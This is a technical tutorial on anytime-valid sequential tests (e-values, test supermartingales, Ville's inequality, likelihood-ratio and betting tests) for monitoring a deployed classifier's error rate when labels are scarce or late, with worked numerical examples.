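# Anytime-valid tests for monitoring a deployed classifier's error when labels are scarce or late

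## Why repeated checks on a model's error raise false alarms

A classifier is a model that assigns each case to a class, such as a card payment to "fraud" or "genuine", or a scan to "tumour" or "clear". Its error rate is the share of cases it gets wrong. Developers measure this rate before release, on cases whose correct answers (labels) they already have. After release, the cases can drift away from those in the test set and the error rate can change as a result, so someone has to keep measuring it. But the team running the model can't tell a mistake from a correct prediction until the true label arrives. Anytime-valid tests are statistical tests that let the team recompute the evidence after every label and stop whenever it likes, while keeping the chance of a false alarm below a level it chose at the start.

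Labels can be scarce or late. They are scarce when, for example, a hospital pays a radiologist to read forty scans a week while the model reads four thousand, even if the forty labels come back promptly. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) uses a similar setup for its sequential test, with a new batch of labelled and unlabelled cases at each step. Labels are late when, for example, a lender learns whether a borrower has defaulted only after months of repayments have fallen due. This week's labels, however many there are, then describe decisions the model made months earlier. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) treats this delay as a separate problem in systems that make risk decisions. Scarcity limits how much evidence a team can gather in a week, whereas lateness makes the evidence old and raises the question of which labels come back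 first. A later section covers late labels; until then, we assume that labels arrive soon after the predictions and in the same order.

### A 5% test that fails more than 5% of the time

Suppose the team will tolerate an error rate of up to 10%. The null hypothesis is that the model's error rate is at most 10%, and rejecting it raises the alarm. A type-I error, or false alarm, is a rejection when the null hypothesis is true. The highest probability of a false alarm that the team will permit is called α, here 5%. Power is the probability of rejecting when the error rate has risen above 10%, for example to 15%. A stopping time is any rule that uses only the data seen so far to decide whether to stop now. "Stop after 500 labels" and "stop at the first alarm" are stopping times, but "stop just before the error rate peaks" is not, because it depends on data not yet seen.

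In a standard test, the team chooses the sample size in advance. It collects, say, 500 labels and computes a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. It raises the alarm if the p-value is 5% or less. If the team tests only once, at the chosen sample size, the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%.

A monitoring team has no natural sample size at which to test. It checks every Monday and raises the alarm the first time the p-value drops below 5%. In effect it acts on the smallest p-value it has seen, and the smallest of many p-values falls below 5% far more often than any particular one does. If p(n) is the p-value after n labels and τ is the first n at which p(n) ≤ α, then P(p(n) ≤ α) ≤ α holds for every fixed n, but P(p(τ) ≤ α) is usually larger than α. A higher p-value on a later Monday does not cancel an alarm already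 raised, so the probability of at least one false alarm can only grow with each check.

How large is the effect? Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*, simulated 10,000 runs of 200 flips of a fair coin, with "the coin is fair" as the null hypothesis. One strategy applied an ordinary z-test after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 flips, each at the nominal 5% level, and rejected if any of the five tests did. It rejected in 16.5% of runs. Five unrelated tests at 5% would have produced at least one false alarm 22.6% of the time; the five looks share most of their data, so their errors partly coincide, but only partly. The other strategy used an e-process, defined below, and rejected as soon as it reached 20. It gave false alarms in 3.1% of runs, although it could reject after any of the 200 flips. (With heads for "wrong" and tails for "right", the flips could be a classifier's record,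 if a dismal one.)

A deployed system may run for years and be checked far more than five times. With no limit on the number of checks, a typical fixed-sample test will eventually reject a true null hypothesis with probability 1. Suppose a model's error rate is exactly at the 10% limit. The z-test divides the excess of errors over the expected number by its standard deviation, and this ratio does not converge as labels accumulate. It keeps fluctuating, more and more slowly, and eventually exceeds any fixed threshold. The statistician Francis Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954.

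A team that checks its model every Monday, testing again as new data arrive, is making an old and very common mistake. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces warnings about the practice to 1940, when William Feller found it in studies of extra-sensory perception. The paper also cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. A well-known study of "power posing" was run in a similar way. Its lead author later described running about 25 subjects, then 10, then 7, then 5, and checking the effect along the way, which had seemed at the time like a way to save money.

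One remedy is to divide the allowed false-alarm probability, α, among the looks. Five looks at 1% each keep the total false-alarm probability at or below 5%, and there are subtler ways to divide α. But the team must then commit to a schedule, and monitoring rarely follows one. For example, an incident may prompt an extra look, or the labelling budget may double.

A p-value also depends on what the analyst would have done had the data come out differently. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) gives the example of eight coin flips that all land heads except the third. If the plan was to flip eight times, the p-value is 0.035. If the plan was to flip until five heads came in a row, it is 0.078, so the same data are significant at the 5% level only under the first plan. Checking the data early can invalidate the final p-value even when the analyst then continues as planned.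 For example, if an analyst plans 10,000 observations and checks the first 5,000, the final p-value is invalid if a lopsided result at that point would have ended the experiment.

### E-values as bets

An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Where the difference matters, "e-statistic" means the rule for computing it and "e-value" means the resulting number. Suppose a ticket costs $1 and pays the e-value in dollars. If the null hypothesis is true, the buyer would not profit on average, so a large payout is a reason to doubt the null hypothesis.

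The running example uses a ticket on a single label that pays 1.5 if the model was wrong and 17/18, about 0.944, if it was right. (The two payouts come from a likelihood ratio, which the next section explains.) At an error rate of exactly 10%, the expected payout is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 17/18 = 1. At 8% it is about 0.99, and it keeps falling as the error rate falls, so the ticket is an e-value for the whole null hypothesis that the error rate is at most 10%. At 15% the expected payout is about 1.03, a small gain on one ticket that compounds over successive tickets.

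A single e-value gives a test through Markov's inequality. Under the null hypothesis, an e-value is non-negative and averages at most 1, so it reaches 20 at most one time in twenty. If it did so more often, those cases alone would push the average above 1. In general, P(E ≥ 1/α) ≤ α, so rejecting the null when E ≥ 20 gives a test at the 5% level.

This does not yet solve the problem of repeated looks. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) notes that e-values built for a fixed time, like p-values, are not generally valid at a stopping time that depends on the data. As an extreme example, suppose a statistic is computed afresh on each week's labels and equals 20 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise. It is a valid e-value every week, but a team that waits for the first 20 will eventually get one, however good the model is.

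### From single bets to a running measure

Carrying the winnings forward fixes this. The bettor starts with 1 unit, stakes all of it on the first label, then stakes whatever remains on each later label, so the payouts multiply. In the extreme example, the bettor goes broke at the first payout of 0 and still has nothing after a later payout of 20.

Each ticket must now meet a slightly stricter requirement. It must be a sequential e-value, which is an e-value for one new observation or batch whose expected value is at most 1 given everything known before. The team may change its ticket as it learns, for example by betting more boldly after a bad month, provided that it fixes the ticket from past data before it sees the next label. Statisticians call such a choice predictable. Without this condition, the team could pick a winning ticket after seeing the label, and its wealth would not be evidence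 of anything.

Write e(t) for the sequential e-value of label t and M(t) for the wealth after t labels, the product of all the e-values so far. If the null hypothesis is true, then

E[M(t) | past] = M(t−1) × E[e(t) | past] ≤ M(t−1).

A test supermartingale is a non-negative process that starts at 1 and whose expected next value, given the past, is never above its current value. With the tickets above, a bettor who sees five errors among the first twenty labels holds about 3.2 units, while one who sees ten errors among the first hundred, exactly the tolerated rate, holds about 0.34. At a 10% error rate, the expected wealth after a hundred labels is still 1, but rare lucky runs raise that average, and the typical bettor against an acceptable model loses money.

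An e-process is a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis at any stopping time. Every test supermartingale is an e-process, but the class of e-processes is wider, which matters for some null hypotheses that contain many distributions. "At most 10%" contains many, since the true error rate could be 10%, 8% or 3%, but a single series of bets is fair or unfavourable at all of these rates, so the product of the payouts is a test supermartingale for all of them. This approach doesn't work for every null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is only that the order of the observations carries no information (exchangeability), then according to Ramdas and colleagues the only bets valid for all its distributions are useless, because the wealth stays constant or shrinks.

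The bettor can instead play a separate game against each distribution in the null hypothesis, bet differently in each, and count only the smallest purse as evidence. If one of these distributions, P, is the true one, the smallest purse may still belong to the game against another distribution. Its expected next value may then exceed its present one, so it need not be a supermartingale. But it never holds more than the purse in the game against P, which has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the bettor stops. Ramdas and Wang give an equivalent definition of an e-process as a process that, for each distribution in the null hypothesis, stays at or below some test martingale for that distribution (a test supermartingale whose expected next value equals its present one). *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) defines e-processes more narrowly, as supermartingales.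 The difference has no practical effect for a plain error rate with prompt labels.

### Ville's inequality

The guarantee for monitoring is Ville's inequality. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that a test supermartingale ever reaches 1/α is at most α, no matter how many labels arrive.

The proof takes a few lines. Let τ be the first time at which M(t) ≥ 1/α, with τ infinite if that never happens. Fix a horizon of n labels, and let the bettor stop at τ or at n, whichever comes first. To stop is simply to put the money in a drawer, which amounts to buying tickets that always pay 1, so the stopped wealth is still a test supermartingale and its expected value is at most 1. If τ ≤ n, the bettor stopped with at least 1/α in hand. Markov's inequality then gives

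1 ≥ E[M(min(τ, n))] ≥ (1/α) × P(τ ≤ n),

and hence P(τ ≤ n) ≤ α. The bound is the same for every n, so it survives as n grows without limit, and the probability of ever crossing is at most α. The result carries over to all e-processes, because at a stopping time their expected value is at most 1 by definition.

So the team sets its alarm at 20 and checks as often as it likes. Polson and colleagues explain what this means for a deployed classifier when the null hypothesis is that its predictions are calibrated, meaning its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. With an alarm at c, the chance of declaring a calibrated model miscalibrated is at most 1/c, regardless of when or why monitoring stops.

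The true false-alarm rate is often below α. Labels come one at a time, so the wealth moves in jumps and can overshoot the threshold of 20. In the running example, a single error can raise it from just under 20 to just under 30, and the bound doesn't account for the excess. A finite horizon lowers the rate further. Both effects contributed to the e-process's false-alarm rate of 3.1%, rather than 5%, in the coin simulation.

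### Reading the wealth

The betting picture also explains why p-values mislead under repeated looks. For any r between 0 and 1, a ticket that pays 1/r if the p-value is at most r, and nothing otherwise, is a fair bet. The reciprocal of the realised p-value is what the bettor would have won by choosing the best r in hindsight. Ramdas and Wang call this "double dipping". An e-value of 20 is the return on a bet placed beforehand. The reciprocal of a p-value of 0.05 is also 20, but the two numbers are not comparable because the second is the return on a bet chosen after seeing the p-value.

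The wealth also does not depend on the plan for when to stop. Once the bettor has chosen the tickets, the eight coin flips yield the same e-value whether the plan was to flip eight times or to stop after five heads in a row. A second team can also add to the evidence. Suppose one team stops with a wealth of 6 because its labelling budget has run out, and a second team collects new labels and multiplies its own stake by 4. The product is 24, and the alarm is legitimate even though the second study was run only because the first looked promising. Two p-values with that history would be hard to combine. In 1947, George Barnard wrote that experimenters consider after each batch whether to go on, perhaps with a changed experiment, and that statistics should allow for this.

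### Origins

Jean Ville proved the inequality in his 1939 thesis, where he used betting strategies to expose flaws in Richard von Mises's theory of randomness, not to develop tests that can stop at any time. Abraham Wald founded sequential analysis in the 1940s with tests that track a likelihood ratio as data arrive, but he designed each test around one stopping rule fixed in advance. From 1967 on, Herbert Robbins and his collaborators came closer to anytime-valid testing with confidence intervals that hold at all times simultaneously and tests that are certain to reject eventually if the null hypothesis is false.

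For decades afterwards, few people worked on the subject. In 2019 Glenn Shafer argued for using the language of betting to report evidence, and Peter Grünwald, Rianne de Heide and Wouter Koolen described e-processes by their behaviour at stopping times. By then several groups were working on the same object under different names. Ramdas and Wang, whose 2025 book collects the theory, recount that they agreed on the name "e-value" with Shafer, Grünwald and Vladimir Vovk in a video call in 2020.

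### What a 5% guarantee leaves open

Ville's inequality limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the alarm will sound when the model gets worse. For example, the constant 1, which corresponds to never betting, is a valid e-process for every null hypothesis, but it will never detect anything. Polson and colleagues make the related point that a valid e-process can have no power if its user sets the alarm boundary without regard to how the evidence is built. The coin simulation does not test detection, since every coin in it was fair. Whether an e-process finds a bad model in a reasonable number of labels depends on the choice of bets, which the field judges by the growth rate of the wealth, a subject for a later section. A monitor that raises no alarm is therefore only weak evidence of a good model, because the bets may have been poor or the labels too few.

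α limits the probability of an alarm when the model is acceptable. It is not the probability that the model is acceptable, either before or after an alarm, and the two can be very different. Suppose 1,000 models are deployed, 900 of them acceptable and 100 not, and each has its own monitor at α = 5%. On average, up to 45 of the acceptable models could set off an alarm. If the monitors catch half of the bad models, that adds 50 true alarms, so nearly half of all alarms could be false even though every monitor meets its guarantee. To estimate the actual share of false alarms, the team also needs to know how common bad models are and how often its test catches them, which Ville's inequality does not provide.

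## Likelihood-ratio tests of an error rate

The ticket in the running example pays 1.5 if the model was wrong and 17/18 if it was right. Each payout compares the probability of that outcome under two error rates. One is the tolerated rate p0, here 10%, and the other is the design error q, here 15%, which the team chooses as a worse rate it would want to detect. A mistake is 0.15/0.10 = 1.5 times as probable at q as at p0, and a correct prediction is 0.85/0.90 = 17/18 times as probable. For any p0 and q, a mistake multiplies the evidence by q/p0 and a correct prediction multiplies it by (1−q)/(1−p0).

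The likelihood of an error rate is the probability it gives to the labels that actually arrived. After n labels with k mistakes among them, the payouts multiply to the likelihood of q divided by the likelihood of p0:

M(n) = (q/p0)^k × ((1−q)/(1−p0))^(n−k)

Such a ratio is a fair bet if the true error rate is p0, the rate in its denominator. Its expected payout is then p0 × q/p0 + (1−p0) × (1−q)/(1−p0) = q + (1−q) = 1. Conversely, any ticket on a single label that is fair at p0 and pays a on a mistake is a likelihood ratio with q = a × p0. A team that chooses how to bet on right and wrong predictions therefore also chooses a design error q, perhaps without knowing it.

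### Ten labels by hand

Suppose the first ten labels show three mistakes, at the third, seventh and eighth labels. The evidence starts at 1 and moves as follows.

| Label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| Evidence | 0.94 | 0.89 | 1.34 | 1.26 | 1.19 | 1.13 | 1.69 | 2.54 | 2.40 | 2.26 |

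About seven correct predictions cancel the evidence from one mistake. Three mistakes in ten predictions always leave the evidence at 2.26, though their order determines how high it climbs along the way. A final value of 2.26 is far below the alarm threshold of 20, as it should be, because even a model with a true error rate of 10% makes at least three mistakes in ten predictions about 7% of the time.

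### Why the test covers every acceptable error rate

The null hypothesis allows any error rate up to 10%, but the denominator contains only the 10% rate. If the true error rate is p, the expected factor for one label is

p × q/p0 + (1−p) × (1−q)/(1−p0) = 1 + (p−p0)(q−p0) / (p0(1−p0)).

The expected factor is linear in p and equals 1 at p = p0. When q is above p0 and p is at or below it, the product (p−p0)(q−p0) on the right side is zero or negative, so the expected factor is at most 1. The 5% limit on false alarms therefore holds for every error rate up to 10%. The argument applies to each label separately, so the error rate can vary, for example between 2% and 9%, as long as the chance of a mistake on the next label, given the past, never exceeds 10%.

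Kojima (2026), in *Likelihood-Ratio E-Value Monitoring for Benchmark-Based Decisions in Early-Phase Oncology Trials*, uses the same statistic in small cancer trials, where a patient's response to treatment replaces a classifier's mistake and p0 is a response rate too low to justify further development. Kojima states the same result for all rates up to p0 and cautions that a rejection is evidence against every one of those rates, but not that the rate equals q. This caution applies equally to classifiers. In the running example, an alarm is evidence that the error rate is above 10%, and 15% is only the rate the team assumed when designing the bet.

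Dividing by the likelihood of the boundary rate also gives the largest expected logarithm that any valid e-value can have when the true rate is q, as Ramdas and Wang show for one-sided null hypotheses of this kind.

Because each extra mistake raises the evidence, the team can use a table of mistake counts instead of doing the arithmetic, as Kojima does for trial protocols. In the running example, the alarm sounds once the number of mistakes in n labels reaches about 6.48 + 0.1236 × n.

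A team that sets a maximum number of labels in advance can use a lower threshold. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) calculates this threshold for coin flips, with a 50% chance of heads as the null hypothesis. For a design rate of 60%, the threshold drops from 20 to about 13.2, which adds about 7 percentage points of power at 150 flips. For a design rate of 90%, it drops only to 16.7, and the gain in power is small. Kojima likewise tunes the thresholds to a fixed schedule of interim looks and warns that the tuned versions no longer permit checks at arbitrary times. Open-ended monitoring has no maximum number of labels, so it has to keep the threshold at 20.

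### Choosing q when the size of the decline is unknown

The simplest choice is to fix q in advance, as one fixes the effect to detect when planning a conventional study. Any q above p0 keeps the false-alarm guarantee, but a poor choice delays detection (measured in a later section). If q is 15% and the true error rate is 12%, the evidence even shrinks in the long run.

A team with no particular decline in mind can set q by the plug-in method. The team estimates the error rate from the labels seen so far, uses the estimate as q for the next label, and updates it after seeing that label. Each q is predictable, meaning it depends only on earlier labels, so the false-alarm guarantee still holds.

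The raw share of mistakes makes a poor estimate early on. If the first prediction is wrong, the estimated error rate is 100%, and the next correct prediction multiplies the evidence by zero, from which it never recovers. Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2019), in *Universal Inference*, suggest a regularised estimate, one pulled towards a moderate value, and also allow the test to hold the evidence at 1 until some labels have come in. For example, the team could proceed as if it had already seen 20 labels with 3 mistakes, and never let q fall below 10%. On the ten labels above, this gives:

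| Label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q for this label (%) | 15.0 | 14.3 | 13.6 | 17.4 | 16.7 | 16.0 | 15.4 | 18.5 | 21.4 | 20.7 |
| Evidence | 0.94 | 0.90 | 1.23 | 1.13 | 1.04 | 0.97 | 1.50 | 2.77 | 2.42 | 2.13 |

The estimate must leave out the label the team is betting on. Suppose the team waits for the first label and then sets q to the best-fitting rate of at least 10%. If the prediction was wrong, the best fit is 100%, and the ticket pays 1/0.10 = 10. If it was right, the best fit is 10%, and the ticket pays 1. At a true error rate of 10%, the expected payout is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, for a ticket that costs 1. If the team refits q to the whole record after every label, the expected "evidence" against a model with an error rate of exactly 10% rises to about 4.0 after ten labels.

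Dividing by this excess would make the statistic valid again at a single sample size chosen in advance. But the right divisor depends on the total number of labels, so the corrected values for successive sample sizes do not form an e-process. Polson and colleagues prove a general version of this for methods borrowed from data compression. Codes fitted to the full sample do not in general give e-processes, while codes that predict each observation from earlier ones do.

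### Averaging over a prior

The team can split its initial stake across many values of q and let each part grow or shrink separately, instead of estimating q. The total wealth is then an average of likelihood ratios, weighted by a prior, a distribution over q chosen before any labels arrive. This is a special case of averaging different tests, which a later section covers.

For right-or-wrong labels, a beta distribution makes a convenient prior, because the average then has a closed form. Its density is proportional to q^(a−1) × (1−q)^(b−1), where a and b work like counts of earlier mistakes and earlier correct predictions. Write B(a, b) for the beta function, the integral of that expression from 0 to 1, and S(a, b) for the probability that a beta-distributed quantity exceeds p0, which standard software computes. If the prior covers only values of q above p0, the evidence after k mistakes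 in n labels is

M(n) = [B(a+k, b+n−k) / B(a, b)] × [S(a+k, b+n−k) / S(a, b)] / [p0^k × (1−p0)^(n−k)].

Without the factor containing S, this is the evidence for a prior on the whole range from 0 to 1. It also equals the result of the plug-in method when the estimate is (a + mistakes so far)/(a + b + labels so far) with no lower limit. With a = 3 and b = 17, that is the estimate in the table above, which never fell below the 10% limit, so the unrestricted average is also 2.13. The restriction multiplies it by 0.936/0.705, giving 2.83. The evidence rises because the restricted prior puts all its weight on error rates above 10%, which three mistakes in ten labels favour.

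The restriction improves efficiency and is also necessary for a valid test of "at most 10%". In the formula for the expected factor, (p−p0)(q−p0) is positive when both p and q are below p0, so the part of the stake on low values of q grows when the model is better than required. Under a uniform prior on the whole range (a = b = 1), 69 correct predictions in a row raise the evidence to 20.5, which triggers an alarm for an error rate above 10% even though the model has made no mistakes. An unrestricted average is a valid test of "exactly 10%", and a perfect record is evidence against that. Restricting the prior to values above 10% lowers the evidence after the same 69 labels to 1/70. The plug-in method needs its lower limit on q for the same reason.

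Ramdas and Wang simulated how much a bettor loses by not knowing the true parameter. They tested whether a normal distribution has mean zero, using data whose true mean was 0.3, and averaged 1,000 runs of 500 observations each. Evidence grew fastest for a bettor who knew the true mean. Once enough data had come in, bettors who estimated the mean from past data or averaged over a grid of values came close to the same rate of growth, and both beat a bettor who held to a wrong mean of 0.1. *Reward Maximization for Pure Exploration* (2024) uses such tests to find options whose average reward exceeds a threshold. It guarantees that, even in the worst case, the plug-in version, which uses estimates from past data, falls short of the best average growth per observation any e-process could achieve by an amount that shrinks roughly like √(log n / n). Both results concern large samples. With forty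 labels a week, the early losses from learning q can last for months, so a team with a firm idea of which decline would matter has good reason to fix q.

### Wald's test and its lower boundary

Wald's sequential probability ratio test uses the same ratio M(n) but can also stop and accept the model. It rejects the null hypothesis when the ratio reaches an upper boundary, accepts it when the ratio falls to a lower boundary, and otherwise continues with another label. If β is the maximum allowed probability of accepting the model when its error rate equals the design error, boundaries of 1/α and β are sufficient to keep both error probabilities within their limits.

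The lower boundary works by Ville's inequality in reverse. As Kojima shows, 1/M(n) is a test supermartingale for the opposite hypothesis, that the rate is at least q. If the model's error rate is 15% or more, 1/M(n) therefore ever reaches 20 with probability at most 5%, which is the same as M(n) falling to 0.05. With α and β both at 5%, the running example has these boundaries:

| Labels seen | Reject (alarm) at | Accept at |
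|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13 or more mistakes | not yet possible |
| 100 | 19 or more | 5 or fewer |
| 200 | 32 or more | 18 or fewer |
| 500 | 69 or more | 55 or fewer |

The earliest possible acceptance comes after 53 correct predictions in a row. Textbooks often give slightly tighter boundaries, (1−β)/α and β/(1−α), which are 19 and 0.053 here. These are approximations that assume the ratio lands exactly on a boundary when it crosses.

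Ramdas and Wang compared Wald's test with the best fixed-sample test on a coin, with 50% heads as the null hypothesis, 60% as the alternative and both error probabilities set at 5%. The fixed-sample test needed 280 flips. Over 10,000 simulated runs, Wald's test with boundaries of 20 and 0.05 used on average 138 flips when the coin was fair and 139 when it landed heads 60% of the time, with about the same power as the fixed-sample test. With a 65% coin, it stopped after 76 flips on average. With a 55% coin, halfway between the hypotheses, the average rose to 235 flips, and both tests rejected the null only about half the time. When the null and alternative are each a single exact rate, no other test with error probabilities as low as those of Wald's test has a smaller average sample size under either rate.

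The test was developed for factory quality control, where an inspector has to accept or reject each lot. Acceptance is less useful for a deployed model, which may be good now and decline later. If a team accepts the model and restarts the test, each restart carries a new 5% chance of a false alarm. The one-sided test never accepts, but its evidence may have fallen far below 1 by the time a decline begins. Acceptance also does not show that the error rate is at most 10%. The bound β applies only to rates of 15% and above, so a model with a 12% error rate may well pass.

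### Null hypotheses without a worst case

The test of "at most 10%" is easy because a single rate, 10%, can represent all the others in the denominator. Many null hypotheses have no such representative. Suppose the team wants to know whether mistakes come in bursts, perhaps because one faulty camera feeds the model for an hour at a time. The null hypothesis is then that mistakes occur independently at some constant rate. That rate could be 3% or 30%, so it is unclear what the denominator should be.

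A Bayes factor, which averages the likelihood over a prior on the null rates, is not necessarily an e-value for every null rate. In the running example, suppose the denominator averages over all rates from 0 to 10% with equal weight. The average chance of a mistake on the first label is then 5%, so the likelihood ratio is 0.15/0.05 = 3 after a mistake and 0.85/0.95, about 0.895, after a correct prediction. For a model with an error rate of exactly 10%, which is still acceptable, the expected ratio is about 1.105, above the e-value limit of 1. Polson and colleagues note that, in general, a Bayes factor is an e-value if the true rate is itself drawn from the prior, but not necessarily for each rate in the null hypothesis.

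Universal inference, the method of Wasserman and colleagues, divides instead by the largest likelihood that any member of the null hypothesis gives to the whole record, including the current label. The numerator still uses only forecasts made from earlier labels. Because dividing by the largest likelihood gives the smallest ratio, the result is, in the betting terms of the previous section, the smallest purse across separate games against each null distribution, with the same forecasts in every game. It is therefore an e-process. The denominator can be fitted to the current label because doing so can only lower the evidence, but fitting the numerator to that label would raise the evidence and invalidate the test.

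*Testing exchangeability* (2021) applies the idea to sequences of zeros and ones, with the likelihood averaged over a prior in the numerator and the maximum likelihood in the denominator. As an artificial example, suppose the team predicts in advance that the classifier will alternate between right and wrong, starting with right, and the first six labels match. This record has probability 1 under the team's forecast. The best-fitting constant error rate is 50%, which gives a probability of (1/2)^6 = 1/64, so the evidence against every constant rate is at least 64.

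The amount of evidence lost in exchange for this generality depends on the problem. For "at most 10%" with q at 15%, universal inference gives less evidence than the boundary ratio when the observed share of mistakes is below 10%. After 5 mistakes in 100 labels, the values are 0.006 and 0.033. But the two values are equal when the observed share is above 10%, and neither can reach 20 otherwise, so both tests raise the alarm at the same label. In general, Ramdas and Wang show that the e-value with the largest expected logarithm is never smaller than the one from universal inference, and in most problems with many null distributions it is sometimes larger. An advantage of universal inference is that adding distributions to the null hypothesis never increases its evidence against that hypothesis, whereas it can increase the optimal e-value.

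Wasserman and colleagues compared standard methods with a fixed-sample version of universal inference that fits the alternative on half the data and computes the ratio on the other half. For the mean of a normal distribution in many dimensions, the squared radius of its confidence region is about four times that of the classical one. In a simulation that tested one normal distribution against a mixture of two with 200 observations, universal inference had less power than a bootstrap test, which resamples from the fitted null model. However, the bootstrap has no proven limit on its false alarms in this problem.

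The method is most valuable where no other valid test is known. *A Sequential Test for Log-Concavity* (2023) uses it to test whether a probability density has a concave logarithm, a null hypothesis that a finite set of parameters can't describe. If the maximum likelihood is hard to compute, an upper bound can replace it, since a larger denominator makes the test more conservative.

All of these tests need a likelihood. Right-or-wrong labels always have one, but many measures of a model's performance do not. Dey, Martin and Williams (2024), in *Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers*, replace the log-likelihood with a negative loss multiplied by a tuning constant, the learning rate. The resulting ratio can have an expected value above 1, so they add a condition that caps the learning rate. Their method tests whether a given parameter value minimises the expected loss. A team could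 use it to check whether its model is still the best of its family, but not whether the model's loss is below an agreed limit.

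## Tests for bounded losses and changing data

Some prediction errors are worse than others. A hospital may score a tumour-detection model by the share of diseased tissue it misses in each scan, and a bank may count a missed fraud as five times as bad as a blocked genuine payment. A loss is a number that measures how bad one prediction was, and the risk is the expected loss. A team often knows the largest possible loss even if it knows little else about the distribution, and dividing by that maximum puts every loss between 0 and 1. This bound is enough to build an e-process without a likelihood.

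### A bet on any loss between 0 and 1

Write z for the loss on the next label and ε for the highest risk the team will tolerate. The label multiplies the evidence by

1 + λ(z − ε),

where the bet λ is predictable and never negative. A loss above ε raises the evidence, a loss below ε lowers it, and a larger λ makes both changes bigger. If the expected loss given the past is r, the expected factor is 1 + λ(r − ε), which is at most 1 whenever r is at most ε. The product of the factors is then a test supermartingale, and Ville's inequality limits false alarms as before.

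The factor must also stay non-negative. It is smallest when z = 0, where it equals 1 − λε, so λ can be at most 1/ε. With a tolerated risk of 10%, λ can lie anywhere from 0 to 10. At λ = 10, a single loss of 0 would permanently reduce the evidence to zero, so practical methods cap λ at, for example, half or three quarters of the maximum.

For right-or-wrong labels, this bet is the likelihood ratio in another notation. With ε = p0, a mistake (z = 1) gives the factor 1 + λ(1 − p0), and a correct prediction (z = 0) gives 1 − λp0. These equal q/p0 and (1−q)/(1−p0) if

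q = p0 + λp0(1 − p0).

In the running example, a design error of q = 15% corresponds to λ = 0.05/0.09, or about 0.556. The maximum bet, λ = 10, corresponds to a design error of 100%, and λ = 5 corresponds to 55%.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) developed this product into a general method for bounded data in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*. Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024) point out in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* that every admissible e-process for the mean of bounded data is a product of this kind. An e-process is admissible if no other e-process is at least as good in every case and better in some, so there is little reason to look for a different form, but λ still has to be chosen.

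The best λ depends on the spread of the losses as well as their average. Suppose every scan has a loss of exactly 0.15. A bet of λ = 0.556 multiplies the evidence by about 1.028 per scan, so it reaches 20 after 110 scans. A bet of 5 multiplies it by 1.25 and reaches 20 after 14 scans. With right-or-wrong labels and the same average loss, a bet of 5 would shrink the evidence over time, because every correct prediction would halve it.

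An older test, derived from Hoeffding's inequality, uses the factor exp(λ(z − ε) − λ²/8). The λ²/8 term allows for the largest variance that losses between 0 and 1 can have, even if the actual variance is tiny. *Power comparison of sequential testing by betting procedures* (Durand and Wintenberger, 2025) gives lower bounds on how long each test can take. For the steady loss of 0.15, the bound for the Hoeffding test implies that it needs at least 600 labels, however the bets are chosen.

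### Adapting the bet to past losses

A fixed bet that is too large loses money in the long run even against a bad model, just as a bet with a design error of 15% does when the true rate is 12%. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024), which uses betting to test which concepts matter to a model's predictions, calls this overshooting. The term here does not refer to the evidence jumping past its threshold.

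A natural remedy is to use the bet that would have earned the most on the losses seen so far. Finding it exactly means solving an equation after every label, so Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also give an approximation:

λ = (m − ε) / (v + (m − ε)²),

where m and v are the mean and variance of past losses. The team sets λ to zero if the formula makes it negative, and caps it as above. The bet grows when past losses lie well above ε and when they vary little. For right-or-wrong labels with a 15% error rate it settles at 0.385, equivalent to a design error of 13.5%, so it is somewhat more cautious than the ideal 0.556.

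The online Newton step adjusts the previous bet instead of computing a new one from scratch. *Black-Box Reductions for Parameter-free Online Learning in Banach Spaces* (2018) used it to choose betting fractions, and Waudby-Smith and Ramdas adapted it to testing. After each label, the team computes

g = (z − ε) / (1 + λ(z − ε)),

the rate at which the logarithm of the latest factor would have risen with a slightly larger bet. It adds g² to a running total A, which starts at 1, and moves the bet by 2.22 × g/A, staying within the allowed range. The bet rises after a high loss and falls after a low one, and the steps shrink as A grows. (The algorithm printed in their paper has the signs for a factor of 1 − λ(z − ε), so a team that copies it for the factor used here must reverse them.)

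Starting from a bet of zero, the ten labels from the previous section, with mistakes at the third, seventh and eighth, give:

| Label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet λ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.09 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 1.26 | 1.66 | 1.55 |
| Evidence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 1.20 | 2.56 | 2.14 | 1.81 |

The fixed bet of 0.556 ended at 2.26. The Newton step gained nothing from the first mistake because it had not yet begun to bet, and it then bet heavily based on very few labels.

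Over longer periods this disadvantage matters less. *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2024) proves that, after n labels, the log-evidence from the Newton step is lower than that of the best fixed bet in hindsight by an amount of order ln n. If the best fixed bet's log-evidence grows in proportion to n, this shortfall becomes a negligible fraction of it. *Cover meets Robbins while Betting on Bounded Data* (2026) averages over many bets, which gives a shortfall of the same order on every sequence and only of order ln ln n on typical sequences.

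### Is the risk acceptable at every step?

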